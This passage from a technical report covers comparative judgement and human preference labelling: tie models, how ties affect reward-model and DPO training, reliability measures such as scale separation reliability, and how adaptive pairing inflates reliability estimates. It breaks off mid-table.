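A single tie is weak evidence that the gap between two candidates is small. Under Davidson's model, a tie is only 1.1 times as likely for an equal pair as for a pair 1 logit apart, and about twice as likely as for a pair 3 logits apart. A tie gives no evidence about which candidate is better, because it is exactly as likely when A leads by 1 logit as when B does. But a win for A is 2.7 times as likely if A leads by 1 logit as if A trails by 1.

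### When a tie button pays

Suppose judges who are allowed to call a tie do so in 20% of their answers on a close pair, and the better candidate's share of the other, decisive answers exceeds one half by a margin m. The evidence about which candidate is better is proportional to the number of decisive answers times m². A hundred answers include 80 decisive ones, so they provide evidence proportional to 80m².

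Without the tie button, judges must pick a side. If they guess at random whenever they would have called a tie, the margin falls to 0.8m and the hundred answers are worth 100 × (0.8m)² = 64m². If their forced choices are as accurate as their other answers, the margin stays at m and the answers are worth 100m². Forced choice does as well as allowing ties when the margin on would-be ties is a little under half of m.

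The Rao–Kupper model predicts a margin well below that. With κ = 1.5 and a gap of 0.2 logits, the better candidate wins 56% of decisive answers. A judge who has to break a tie and goes by whatever slight difference they perceive picks the better candidate only 51% of the time. Davidson's model makes no prediction about forced choices, so the margin has to be measured.

Gill and Bramley's study gives a rough idea of when to allow ties, if we assume its examiners would have called a tie whenever they weren't confident. In Physics, they were right on 70% of the choices they were unsure about and 81% of the rest. These are 20 and 31 percentage points above chance, so forcing a choice was worthwhile. In History, they were right on slightly less than half of their unsure choices, so a tie button would have been better. A developer can run the same check on a sample of its own pairs by forcing a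 choice, asking for confidence, and comparing the unsure answers with labels from experts who had more time.

### What a draw between models means

On public arenas, where visitors vote between two models' answers, a draw may be due to the prompt rather than to the models being equally good. If a visitor asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both answer correctly, so a draw doesn't show how they compare on a hard proof.

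Counting draws as half a win for each model can distort a ranking, because the scores then depend on how many easy prompts visitors submit. Suppose one model wins 80% of votes on hard prompts, and every easy prompt ends in a draw. If 200 of 1,000 prompts are easy, the better model has 640 wins and 200 draws, for a score of 74%, or a lead of 1.05 logits. If 500 are easy, it scores 65%, a lead of 0.62 logits. Dropping the draws gives 80%, or 1.39 logits, in both cases. Half-wins make sense for predicting how much a typical visitor would gain by switching models, since typical visitors do ask easy questions.

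Draws also depend on the models being compared. Lee's tie rates for Chatbot Arena were 21% for the closest pairs of models and 11% for the median pair. If we fit the tie parameter to the closest pairs, Davidson's model predicts about 17% at the median margin and the Rao–Kupper model about 15%. The observed rate falls faster than either predicts, so closeness seems to matter, although there are only six pairs in the closest group. But the median pair still draws 11% of the time, even though one model wins 82% of the decisive votes. Easy prompts could account for many of those draws. An analyst could allow for this by fitting a separate tie parameter for each kind of prompt.

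### Training on ties

A developer can drop ties, count them as half a win for each response, or train with a loss based on one of the tie models.

Dropping ties and counting each tie as half a win for each response give different estimates of the gap between the two responses. If Davidson's model is right and the true gap is 1 logit, dropping ties gives an estimate of 1 logit, while fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with half-wins gives 0.80. If the Rao–Kupper model is right, the estimates for the same gap are 1.19 with ties dropped and 0.96 with half-wins. With enough votes on a pair, neither method changes which response ranks higher.

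Counting a tie as half a win for each candidate is closer to using a tie-aware loss than it looks. Under Davidson's model, which accounts for ties, training changes the estimated gap in proportion to the actual result minus the expected one, where a win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. If a reward model estimates that A is ahead by 1 logit, A's expected result is 0.69. A win for A raises the gap by 0.31, a tie lowers it by 0.19 and a loss lowers it by 0.69. With half-wins, an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowers the gap by 0.23 after a tie, which is close to the 0.19 under Davidson's model.

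Recording ties as wins is much worse. In DPO, the estimated gap between two responses starts at zero because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. A pair labeled as a tie has zero gradient at that point, and if training later opens a gap, the gradient moves it back toward zero. Ordinary DPO requires a winner, so a tied pair instead starts with a gradient of size ½ in favor of whichever response happened to be recorded as the winner.

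*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares ordinary DPO with versions built on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to the training data made the policy worse at the task with ordinary DPO, but not with the other two versions. Including ties also kept the policy closer to the reference model and made it better at telling tied pairs from clear preferences.

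One would expect this closeness to the reference model, because under the DPO formula that model already gives every tied pair a gap of zero. These results are a strong reason not to train on ties as if they were wins, but a weaker reason to keep ties instead of dropping them. A developer can also keep the policy near the reference model by raising β, the constant in the DPO formula.

A developer loses nothing by dropping ties between near-copies. But if one response is clearer and the other more accurate, a tie is evidence that judges value the extra clarity about as much as the extra accuracy. Training on that tie can help correct a reward model that overvalues clarity.

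### Asking how much better

A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" adds little information about near-ties, even though it lets a judge indicate that a gap is small and still give its direction. The table illustrates this for a judge who perceives the gap with a logistic error, as in the Rao–Kupper model. It compares the Fisher information in a forced choice, an answer with a tie button (κ = 1.5), and an ideal answer that reports the perceived gap exactly.

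| Gap in logits | Forced choice | With a tie button | Exact strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

When the gap between candidates is 3 logits, a perfect report of preference strength gives about as much information as seven forced choices. At a tie it gives only as much as one and a third, and any real scale gives less. Strength ratings are most useful when gaps vary widely, as they do early in training, because they distinguish large gaps from small ones. Once nearly every answer is "slightly better", the rating adds little to the choice.

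Judges also use such scales differently. In Gill and Bramley's study, one Physics examiner's "not confident" choices were right 87.5% of the time, while another's "very confident" choices were right only 73% of the time. Van Daal and colleagues found similar variation in perceived difficulty. The standard deviation of judges' average ratings was 0.33 to 0.42, on a scale where all ratings together had a standard deviation of 1. Some judges' ratings also responded to the gap more than others'.

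Confidence and difficulty aren't quite the same as strength, since a judge can be certain that one essay is slightly better. But judges can vary in how they use a strength scale too. Comparing two essays cancels out a judge's severity, but asking for the size of the difference reintroduces a form of it, because one judge's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". An analyst can estimate separate thresholds for each judge, though this requires many answers from each one. Reducing the ratings to wins and losses, as many developers do, avoids the problem but discards any useful information about the size of the difference.

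### Choosing a format when near-ties are common

Forced choice suits an exam board better than an AI developer. A board fits a scale to its judgments, so it can see which essays are close even if no judge ever calls a tie. A developer with one label per pair learns only which response won, so it can't tell a near-tie from a clear win. In that case, "no difference" or "slightly better" may be the judge's only way to record that the pair was close.

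For pairs that differ in substance, Gill and Bramley's design is a good compromise. Judges must choose, then say how sure they are. If the unsure choices are no better than chance, the developer can convert them to ties before training. Requiring a choice is useful because a judge's preference can't be recovered from a tie. But judges still spend time on hard pairs and use tiebreakers, so a tie button is better when a check shows that the forced choices mostly follow length or style.

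Judges should have a button for near-copies, such as "practically the same", so they don't have to hunt for a difference. Keeping this answer separate from "different but equally good" also lets the developer discard near-copies but keep the ties that show how judges weigh one quality against another.

When judges are torn because each candidate is better in its own way, a narrower question may work better than any answer button. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives an example from training a model to simulate a maze. One route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps and obeys the rules. A judge may well choose the short route if asked which is better at the task, but may choose the long one if asked which is more realistic.

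## Estimating reliability and setting the number of judgements

A comparative judgement session always produces a ranking, even if the judges choose at random. Before using the ranking, an exam board needs to know how closely other judges would reproduce it and how many judgements are needed to make it dependable. Both depend on how much the essays differ as well as how well people judge them, so a number of judgements that is enough for a varied batch can be far too small for a batch of similar essays.

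### Three measures of reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates rather than from error. CJ software usually reports scale separation reliability (SSR), which estimates this share from the fitted scale:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{S^2 - \text{MSE}}{S^2}$$

Here S² is the variance of the estimated quality scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. Random error increases S² because some candidates win more often than they should and others less often. Subtracting MSE from S² gives an estimate of the variance of true quality. If the scores have a variance of 2.1 and the average squared standard error is 0.5, the estimated variance of true quality is 1.6 and SSR is 0.76.

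Split-half reliability is more direct. An analyst divides the judges into two groups at random, fits a separate scale to each group's decisions, and correlates the two sets of scores. Analysts usually repeat this about 100 times and take the median correlation. Each scale uses only half the data, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full scale. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1+r), roughly corrects for this, turning a correlation of 0.6 into 0.75. The analyst can split the judgements instead of the judges, but then each judge's quirks influence both scales and make them agree more than scales from two separate panels would.

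The third measure is the squared correlation between true and estimated scores, which Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) call benchmark reliability in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*. It can be computed only in simulations, where the true scores are known.

Researchers borrowed SSR from Rasch models, which place students and exam questions on a common scale, and for years nobody checked what it meant for comparisons. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Scale Separation Reliability*, using data from 26 groups of judges. Allowing for sampling error, they estimated that the difference between SSR and the split-half correlation ranged from −0.1 to 0.4, and called this just acceptable. That judgement is generous, since a difference of 0.4 could separate an excellent scale from a poor one.

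SSR can be too high because it assumes that all judges respond to the same quality scores. Its standard errors don't fully reflect persistent disagreement among judges about what makes a good essay. The widest gap that Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) describe in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* is between an SSR of 0.76 and a split-half reliability of 0.26, in an unpublished study with nine novice judges. Adaptive pairing also inflates SSR.

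A single reliability figure for the whole scale also doesn't show whether two essays at a grade boundary are in the right order. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) argues for measures that reflect the uncertainty in candidates' ranks.

Neither SSR nor split-half reliability can detect a bias that all judges share. Suppose quality has a variance of 0.1, and judges also favour longer text, giving it a bonus that is independent of quality and has a variance of 0.3. With 12 judgements per candidate and random pairing, the bias raises SSR from about 0.22 to 0.51, because the candidates seem further apart. The squared correlation between estimated scores and quality falls from 0.22 to 0.13. Splitting the judges doesn't reveal the bias, because both halves favour longer text.

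### How spread limits reliability

Suppose the software pairs candidates at random and each one receives N judgements. If we treat the opponents' scores as known, a judgement provides as much information about the candidate's own score as about the gap, namely p(1−p), where p is the chance of winning. Writing w for the average of p(1−p) over random pairs and σ² for the spread, this gives

$$\text{reliability} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1/(Nw)}$$

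Crompvoets and colleagues use a spread of 1.59 as a realistic value, based on 135 Flemish students' essays about having children. If quality follows a bell curve, w is then 0.162. Twelve judgements provide 12 × 0.162 = 1.94 units of information, so the squared standard error is 0.515 and the reliability is 1.59/2.105, or 0.76.

With a spread of 0.1, the matches are closer and each judgement is more informative. The value of w rises to 0.239, and the squared standard error after 12 judgements falls to 0.349. But the candidates also differ much less in quality, so the reliability is only 0.1/0.449, or 0.22. A reliability of 0.7 would require a squared standard error of 0.043, which takes about 98 judgements per candidate.

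| Spread | Better candidate wins, on average | Two judges agree | Reliability at 12 judgements | Judgements for a reliability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.59 | 76% | 68% | 0.76 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 59% | 0.55 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 52% | 0.22 | 98 |
| 0.025 | 54% | 51% | 0.07 | 378 |

These figures are slightly optimistic. The opponents' scores are also estimates, which adds about a tenth to the squared standard error at 12 judgements. The best and worst candidates also have lopsided matches, which provide less information. Allowing for both lowers the 0.76 to about 0.73 and the 0.22 to about 0.21. For the essays about having children, which had 18 judgements each, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.82, close to the SSR of 0.81 that Verhavert and colleagues report.

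Once the spread is small, halving it doubles the number of judgements needed. Spread is a squared distance, so halving the typical gap between essays quadruples the number needed, which matches the 1/margin² rule for a single pair.

The judges also affect the spread, because logits measure differences in quality relative to the noise in people's judgements. If judges respond half as strongly to every difference, all the gaps halve and the spread falls to a quarter. Verhavert and colleagues list several cases in which different people judged the same candidates. Seven recruitment consultants compared 42 CVs, with 22 judgements per CV, and reached an SSR of 0.88. Two groups of about fifty psychology students compared the same CVs, with 15 judgements per CV, and reached 0.62 and 0.66. By the formula, 22 judgements per CV would have raised the students' figures only to about 0.70 and 0.74. Nine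 professors compared 22 reflective essays by medical interns and reached 0.77 with 19 judgements per essay, while 35 laypeople reached 0.67 with 30.

A low SSR may therefore mean that the candidates are close in quality or that the judges can't tell them apart. A high SSR doesn't show that the same judges will be reliable when candidates are closer. If a developer tests a panel on varied responses from early in training and gets an SSR of 0.76, the same panel working just as carefully may get 0.22 on later responses that are more alike.

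### Recommended numbers of judgements

Verhavert's group conducted a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments, summarised by Kinnear and colleagues. Of the characteristics Verhavert's group examined, only the number of judgements per candidate had a significant relationship with SSR. They recommended 10 to 14 judgements per candidate for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. The formula above gives 9 and 35 at a spread of 1.59, so their advice is good for ordinary school essays.

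Kinnear and colleagues collected the original decisions from 101 judging sessions, about a quarter of them outside education. The candidates included mathematical proofs, images of solar eruptions and Brazilian government ministries. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half reliability was 0.79. SSR exceeded the usual standard of 0.7 in 96 sessions, but split-half reliability did so in only 68.

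SSR and split-half reliability had a correlation of 0.86 across the 64 sessions that the researchers knew to be non-adaptive. On the best-fit line for these sessions, an SSR of 0.7 corresponds to a split-half reliability of 0.38, or about 0.55 after the Spearman–Brown correction. An SSR of 0.8 corresponds to 0.58, or 0.73 corrected. This supports the paper's advice to require an SSR of 0.8 instead of 0.7. The researchers also calculated SSR from half the judges in each session. In 32 of the 35 sessions where this SSR was above 0.8, the scores from the two halves correlated above 0.7.

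They recommend 20 judgements per candidate, the same as the usual rule of thumb. The number of judgements explained only 28% of the variation in SSR between sessions, and doubling the number was associated with an SSR increase of just 0.02. Within a single set of essays, the effect can be much larger. At a spread of 1.59, going from 12 to 24 judgements raises reliability from 0.76 to 0.86. This effect is harder to see when comparing sessions because many already have an SSR near 1 and they differ in their candidates and judges. Researchers may also collect more judgements when they expect a set to be difficult, which would make the effect look smaller.

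In three taste-test sessions (cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza), SSR stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 judgements per candidate. By the formula, their spread was below about 0.17. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that this is because people like different foods. Strong but opposing preferences can produce a narrow spread, just as real equality can.

Crompvoets and colleagues used simulations to compare SSR with the true reliability. They created sets of 20, 30, 50 and 100 candidates with spreads of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.59 and 3, and ran each combination 100 times. Each run began with a chain of comparisons linking all the candidates, then added random pairs until each candidate had 200 judgements. They refitted the scale after every comparison.

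When the spread was zero, all candidates were equal, so SSR should also have been zero. With 30 candidates, SSR was too high until each had about 25 judgements. With 100 candidates, SSR took about 40 judgements to settle close to the correct value. With 20, it was too high only briefly and then about 0.2 too low. A small positive SSR from a dozen judgements per candidate is therefore poor evidence that the candidates differ.

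At the other spreads, SSR was usually close to benchmark reliability within 30 judgements per candidate. Estimating the spread needed more judgements, between 24 and 119 on average. With fewer than 24, the estimate is likely to be too high. A board checking whether its essays are nearly tied can therefore overestimate the spread if it collects only its usual number of judgements.

The researchers recommend at least 41 judgements per candidate because, at that number, SSR was very unlikely to fall more than 0.10 below benchmark reliability in their hardest case with real differences between candidates (20 candidates and a spread of 0.5). A tolerance of 0.05 requires 72 judgements, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires more than 200. These minimums help researchers estimate how reliable a scale is, but they don't ensure that it is reliable. Scores from 15 judgements per candidate may be good enough,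 but researchers can't use SSR to confirm that. At a spread of 0.1, even 41 judgements give a reliability of only about 0.49, and the 20 that Kinnear and colleagues recommend give 0.32.

Crompvoets and colleagues advise using SSR only if the pairing isn't adaptive, the judges share one view of quality, and the spread is at least 1. This excludes spreads below 1, where a developer with nearly tied responses would most want a trustworthy reliability estimate. The advice is also hard to follow because nobody knows the true spread beforehand and estimating it takes many judgements.

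### Reliable scales from similar essays

*Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* seems to contradict this pessimism. It tested CJ on essays by learners of English that were chosen to be long and similar in proficiency. In the first of two studies, 69 judges, mostly linguists, compared 48 essays on the value of university degrees. The essays that had grades from a marking scheme ranged from B1+ to C1 on the European scale of language proficiency (upper intermediate to advanced). SSR reached 0.82 with about 27 judgements per essay. In the second study, which used 50 essays on five topics, SSR also reached 0.82, with about 24 judgements per essay.

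But a narrow range of grades doesn't always mean a narrow spread in logits. By the formula, an SSR of 0.82 after 27 judgements implies a spread of about 0.9, which is a little over half that of the essays about having children and nine times the 0.1 in the worked example. The essays also needed more judgements than usual. In the first study, SSR reached 0.7 only after 18 judgements per essay and 0.8 after 25, whereas an earlier study of shorter, more varied learner essays had reached about 0.90 after 11. The longer texts may have contributed, but neither study tested length separately.

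A reliable scale can also contain many near-ties. In the first study, judges clearly separated essays graded B1+ or B2 from those graded B2+ or C1. But the average ranks of the B1+ and B2 essays were almost the same, and the difference between B2+ and C1 was not statistically significant. The SSR of 0.82 may be due in large part to the gap between the lower and upper groups, so the order within each group may still be unreliable.

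### Comparing or marking

Supporters of CJ argue that people are better at comparing two things than at judging one on its own. *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* contrasts this with the simpler explanation that CJ works because it collects many decisions quickly. If the simpler explanation is right, a board might do as well by having several people mark each essay.

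Benton and Gallacher (2018) tested this in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* They used 150 English essays from exams for 16-year-olds. Sixteen examiners had compared random pairs, with about 13 judgements per essay, and another 17 had each marked every essay. The researchers used the marks to recreate the comparison data. For each pair a judge had compared, they took the marks that one of the 17 markers had given those two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, choosing at random if the marks were equal. They then fitted a scale to these results in the usual way.

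They compared the methods by how well the scores correlated with the same students' English coursework and their results in English literature.

| Method | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's severity and range | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, adjusted in the same way | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
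| Real comparisons | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Real comparisons predicted the other results no better than comparisons rebuilt from marks, so putting two essays side by side brought no visible benefit. Comparing took longer than double marking and predicted about as well. The software timed the comparisons, but the marking times are rough because examiners estimated them in a questionnaire, giving one figure for two questions together.

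The study also checked whether judges preferred longer essays. Very short essays scored low under both CJ and marking, and the relation between length and score was about the same for each. This is evidence that CJ doesn't add a length bias of its own, but the two methods could still share one.

Part of CJ's advantage over a single raw mark came from the statistical modelling, which Benton and Gallacher call the "fancy statistics". Adjusting single marks statistically closed almost half the gap. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (Jones, 2025) reanalysed published CJ studies using raw scores instead of fitted ones, which reduced reliability and validity in about a fifth of cases. The model seems to be a useful safeguard, but most studies didn't need it.

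In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) ran a newer trial with fifteen examiners and three sets of 150 essays, again from exams for 16-year-olds. The methods included CJ and "levels-only" marking, in which examiners placed each essay in one of a few broad levels for content, and again for technical accuracy, without choosing an exact mark. Levels-only marking took about 3 minutes per essay, compared with 9 for normal marking and just under 4 for comparing a pair.

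Levels-only marking of 1,000 essays by three examiners would take 157 hours. Its reliability was 0.84, and its marks had a correlation of 0.71 with marks on a similar essay from another exam. CJ reached the same correlation with 10 judgements per essay, which would take 304 hours, and its reliability was 0.75. Normal marking by one examiner would take 149 hours, and its correlation was between 0.60 and 0.64. The differences in correlation between CJ and levels-only marking weren't statistically significant, and the reliabilities come from different scales and formulas. It is more certain that levels-only marking takes less time than CJ, although the researchers didn't count training and monitoring.

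Their figures also show that SSR can be too low when there are few judgements. CJ's reliability was 0.38 with 4 judgements per essay and 0.87 with about 19. A correlation with an outside measure should fall in proportion to the square root of reliability, so the correlation of 0.74 at about 19 judgements should have fallen to about 0.49 at 4. It fell only to 0.61, which suggests that the scores from 4 judgements were more reliable than reported.

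This research gives developers one less reason to insist on comparisons. If several judges each rate every response to a prompt, the developer can adjust for each judge's severity and derive a preference between any two responses. Four responses rated by three judges take 12 ratings and provide evidence about six pairs. But ratings only separate candidates that fall into different levels. If every judge puts two late responses in the top level, the ratings don't show which is better, whereas a forced choice might. The examiners also had a mark scheme refined over years, and no equivalent exists for a request for a poem or personal advice.

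### When each pair has one label

None of the three measures works on a typical preference dataset. A response that appears in only one comparison has no finite score or standard error, so SSR can't be calculated. If the developer splits the judges into two groups, the groups have no pairs in common, so their judgements can't be compared. Benchmark reliability requires the true order, which the developer doesn't have.

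*JudgmentBench* (2026) comes close to a benchmark with human judges. For each task, it uses responses constructed to be intermediate, good or excellent, and checks how well comparisons and rubric scores recover that order. A developer can test judges in the same way, but success on deliberately constructed differences is not evidence that they can order two responses from a nearly converged policy.

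A developer can also train two reward models, each on labels from a different half of the judges, then correlate the score gaps they predict for new pairs of responses to the same prompt. Correlating raw scores could overstate agreement, because both models may score some prompts higher than others. The correlation tests what the models have learned rather than the labels, and the models may also agree because they started from the same language model.

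The most direct substitute for split-half reliability is to have several judges relabel a small part of the data. The developer draws pairs at random from the current batch, because picking only pairs that look hard would make the whole batch seem less reliable than it is. Each pair goes to, say, ten judges who haven't seen the earlier label, and the developer chooses separately for each judge which response appears on the left.

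The developer then splits the judges into two groups. For pair i, let aᵢ be the share of the first group that prefers response 1 and bᵢ the share of the second group. The measure of agreement is

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(b_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where n is the number of pairs. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other prefer response 1, the pair contributes 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If the groups lean in opposite directions, with 60% and 40%, it contributes −0.01. Random errors in the two groups are independent and cancel out over many pairs, so V estimates the average squared margin. Averaging it over many random splits makes it steadier.

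The square root of V is a typical margin. If V is 0.01, the typical margin is 0.10, and finding the better response in a pair with that margin takes about 263 judgements. Multiplying V by 4 gives the reliability of one label, here 0.04, so only 4% of the variation in labels comes from real differences in how judges see the pairs. At a spread of 0.1, V would be about 0.011.

V can be positive by chance, so the developer compares it with values calculated from shuffled labels. A program shuffles each judge's left and right answers among the pairs that the judge saw. This keeps habits such as favouring the left side but breaks any connection between the answers and the responses. The program then recalculates V and repeats both steps 1,000 times. If the real V is higher than at least 950 of the shuffled values, the judges probably agree about something in the responses.

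To estimate reliability, it's better to label fewer pairs many times than many pairs twice. Suppose judges split 60 to 40 on every pair. Two judges then agree 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Detecting the difference with 90% power takes about 6,600 pairs with two labels each, or about 13,000 labels. With ten judges per pair, each pair provides 45 comparisons between judges instead of one, so about 180 pairs and 1,800 labels are enough. However, a sample of 180 pairs may miss kinds of prompt that are rare in the batch.

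The labels can still be useful when V is zero. With 100 pairs and ten judges each, a V of zero is compatible with a typical margin of about 0.09. It could also come from firm but opposing preferences, as with the coffee. To check for such preferences, the developer can send some judges their own pairs again a few weeks later, once they have forgotten their answers. If they mostly repeat their choices while disagreeing with each other, the candidates differ in ways that matter to individual judges, and the developer has to decide whose preferences to follow. If they contradict themselves about half the time, they see little difference between the candidates.

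Like a high SSR, a high V may reflect a shared bias. To check for a bias towards length, the developer can recalculate V using only pairs whose responses are about the same length, with a fresh set of shuffles. If V drops to the shuffled level, length may account for much of the agreement, though the smaller sample also makes a real preference harder to detect. The same check works for anything else the developer can measure, such as the number of headings or bullet points, but not for a bias that nobody has thought of.

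## Choosing pairs from earlier results

The calculations in the previous section apply when software pairs candidates at random. With ordinary school essays, random pairing wastes some of the judges' time, because one essay is often plainly better and the result reveals little about how much better it is. Adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) is meant to avoid such pairs by using earlier results to choose which essays to compare next.

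Adaptive pairing can reduce the number of judgements needed when essays differ widely, but it hardly helps when the candidates are nearly tied. It can also make a scale look far more reliable than it is.

### The ACJ algorithm

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the version of ACJ that Pollitt helped develop for e-scape, a research project at Goldsmiths, University of London. Twenty-eight judges used it in 2009 to rank 357 design and technology portfolios, each recording seven hours of a student's work.

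Every portfolio appeared in each round of judging. In the first round, the software paired portfolios at random and gave each winner a point. In the next three, it paired portfolios with the same number of points, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After four rounds the portfolios fell into five bands, from zero points to four.

The software then fitted a scale to the results, which gave each portfolio a provisional score. From then on it looked for pairs about 0.67 logits apart. At that distance the better portfolio should win two times in three, so judges can usually see a difference. The comparison still provides about 90% as much information as one between exactly tied portfolios. After each round the software refitted the scale and chose new pairs from the updated scores. It also evened out the number of judgements per portfolio and avoided showing a judge the same pair twice.

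Pollitt and colleagues expected savings like those of computer-adaptive tests, which can halve the number of questions by matching each one to the student's estimated ability. The first results seemed to support this, as the e-scape session stopped after 17 rounds with a reliability of 0.95.

The reported reliability was even higher in the geography session described earlier. Whitehouse and Pollitt used three Swiss rounds before the software began to pair essays by score. Reliability passed 0.9 by the seventh round and reached 0.97 after twelve and a half. When two examiners marked answers to a similar geography question in the ordinary way, their marks correlated at only 0.59.

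The scale looks odd, though. The best essay scored 10.5 logits and the worst −12.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge comparing the two would prefer the worst essay about once in twelve billion comparisons. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.96 logits, about twice the usual figure for CJ.

A reliability of 0.97 is also hard to reach with so few judgements. Even if every pair had been an exact tie, twelve and a half judgements per essay would leave a squared standard error of at least 0.32. For a reliability of 0.97, the true standard deviation would have to be at least 3.2 logits, compared with about 1.3 for the Flemish essays about having children.

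### High reliability from random judgements

In 2015 Bramley tested adaptive comparative judgment by simulation. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) reported in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* that adaptive pairing could produce a scale separation reliability above 0.8 from random data, when it should be close to zero.

The International Baccalaureate and Digital Assess, the company that then ran the ACJ software, found a similar problem when two teams of real judges ranked the same theory of knowledge essays. SSR was 0.95, but Kimbell reports that the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.64. If the SSR had been accurate and the teams had valued the same things, the correlation would also have been about 0.95. The gap was smaller in two mathematics studies that used the same algorithm, where SSR was around 0.9 and separate teams' rankings had correlations of 0.86 and 0.87.

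Pollitt replied that Bramley's simulations didn't resemble real judging, where essays differ much more in quality. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello thought this argument was circular, because Pollitt had based his idea of a realistic spread on earlier ACJ sessions, whose spread was itself in doubt.

Bramley and Vitello then ran the comparison with real examiners, using the same 150 GCSE English essays as Benton and Gallacher's study of marking. One group judged pairs that an adaptive algorithm chose, and another judged random pairs.

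| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 |
| Judgements per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| Standard deviation of scores, in logits | 4.65 | 1.77 |
| Reported reliability | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Reliability after correcting the scale | 0.84 | – |

To find out how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale, the researchers had judges from the adaptive group compare nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays. This way, chance results early on couldn't affect which essays an essay was compared with. Correcting the stretch with these results lowered the adaptive reliability from 0.97 to 0.84.

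The corrected figure is still higher than 0.72, but the experiment gives little reason to think that adaptive pairing made the scores any better. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) compared both sets of scores with the principal examiner's marks for the same essay and for a different one. The scores from random pairs agreed slightly better with those marks. If the adaptive scale really had a reliability of 0.84, its correlations with the marks should have been about 8% higher than those of the other scale. Different judges worked on the two scales, which may explain part of this discrepancy.

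The reported reliability of 0.97 was almost certainly impossible. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed all the judgements together, including those from random pairs, and found a standard deviation of about 1.5 logits. With that spread and 14.4 judgements per essay, no pairing rule could achieve a reliability above about 0.89.

### How luck stretches the scale

Suppose a school has 160 equally good essays, and its judges toss a coin for every decision. After four Swiss rounds, ten essays have four wins, 40 have three, 60 have two, 40 have one and ten have none. Random pairing would produce much the same pattern by luck, but adaptive pairing prevents later judgements from correcting it.

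Suppose the software has placed essay A, one of the ten with four wins, 2.5 logits above average. Essay A then wins four of its next eight comparisons, as one would expect from coin tosses.

If the software picks A's opponents at random, most will have scores near the average. An essay 2.5 logits ahead should win 7.4 out of eight comparisons, so the software lowers A's score when it wins only four. With eight wins out of twelve against average essays, A ends up about 0.7 logits above average. More judgements would bring its score closer to the average.

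An adaptive algorithm instead pairs A with the other essays that have four wins, because their scores are also near 2.5. The model now predicts that A will win four times out of eight. A does win four, so the software leaves its score unchanged, even though A is no better than any other essay in the school.

The distance between these ten essays and the other 150 then depends on the ten essays' 40 comparisons in the opening rounds, all of which they won. In practice the software would also match A with some essays with three wins, which would lower A's score a little. But it would almost never match A with an essay from the bottom of the scale, which is the comparison most likely to show that the two are equal. The same happens in reverse to the ten essays with no wins.

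Real judges don't choose at random, so the scale also reflects real differences between essays. Luck matters most when those differences are small or each essay has had only a few judgements. SSR's allowance for random error assumes that errors in the scores don't affect which pairs are chosen.

Hamilton and Tawn describe the same problem in terms of probability. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same scores for the same comparisons and results, no matter how the software chose the pairs. But adaptive pairing makes results that produce extreme scores more likely.

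A stretched scale may still put the essays in roughly the right order, so the stretching matters less if a school needs only a ranking. It matters more when an exam board turns scores into grades or uses SSR to decide when to stop.

### Wider gaps between opponents

In response, No More Marking stopped investigating its adaptive algorithm, while Digital Assess kept adaptive pairing but reduced it after Camila Rangel-Smith and Declan Lynch (2018) simulated sessions with 100 candidates and 40 rounds.

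They found that SSR was too high for about the first ten rounds whatever the settings, and that adaptive pairing inflated it further when judges were inconsistent. They recommended that opponents be at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart, instead of 0.67, and that users not trust SSR until round 15 with a gap of 1.5, or round 12 with a gap of 2.5. RM, the company that later bought the algorithm, adopted these recommendations.

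Kimbell asked Bramley about the new rules in 2020. Bramley thought that a gap of 1.5 logits was sensible and that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation, assuming a realistic standard deviation of 1.9 logits. But Bramley questioned whether adaptive pairing was still worth using, since random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell answers that adaptivity is a matter of degree, so a platform can use less of it without dropping it entirely.

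Fisher information calculations support Bramley's doubt. A comparison between essays 1.5 logits apart provides information of 0.149. With a standard deviation of 1.9, a random pair provides about 0.125 on average, so the repaired algorithm gains at most a fifth over random pairing. At a gap of 2.5 logits, the information is 0.070, much less than the random-pair average.

| Rounds | SSR in the simulation, gap of 1.5 logits | Random pairs, by the earlier formula |
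|---|---|---|
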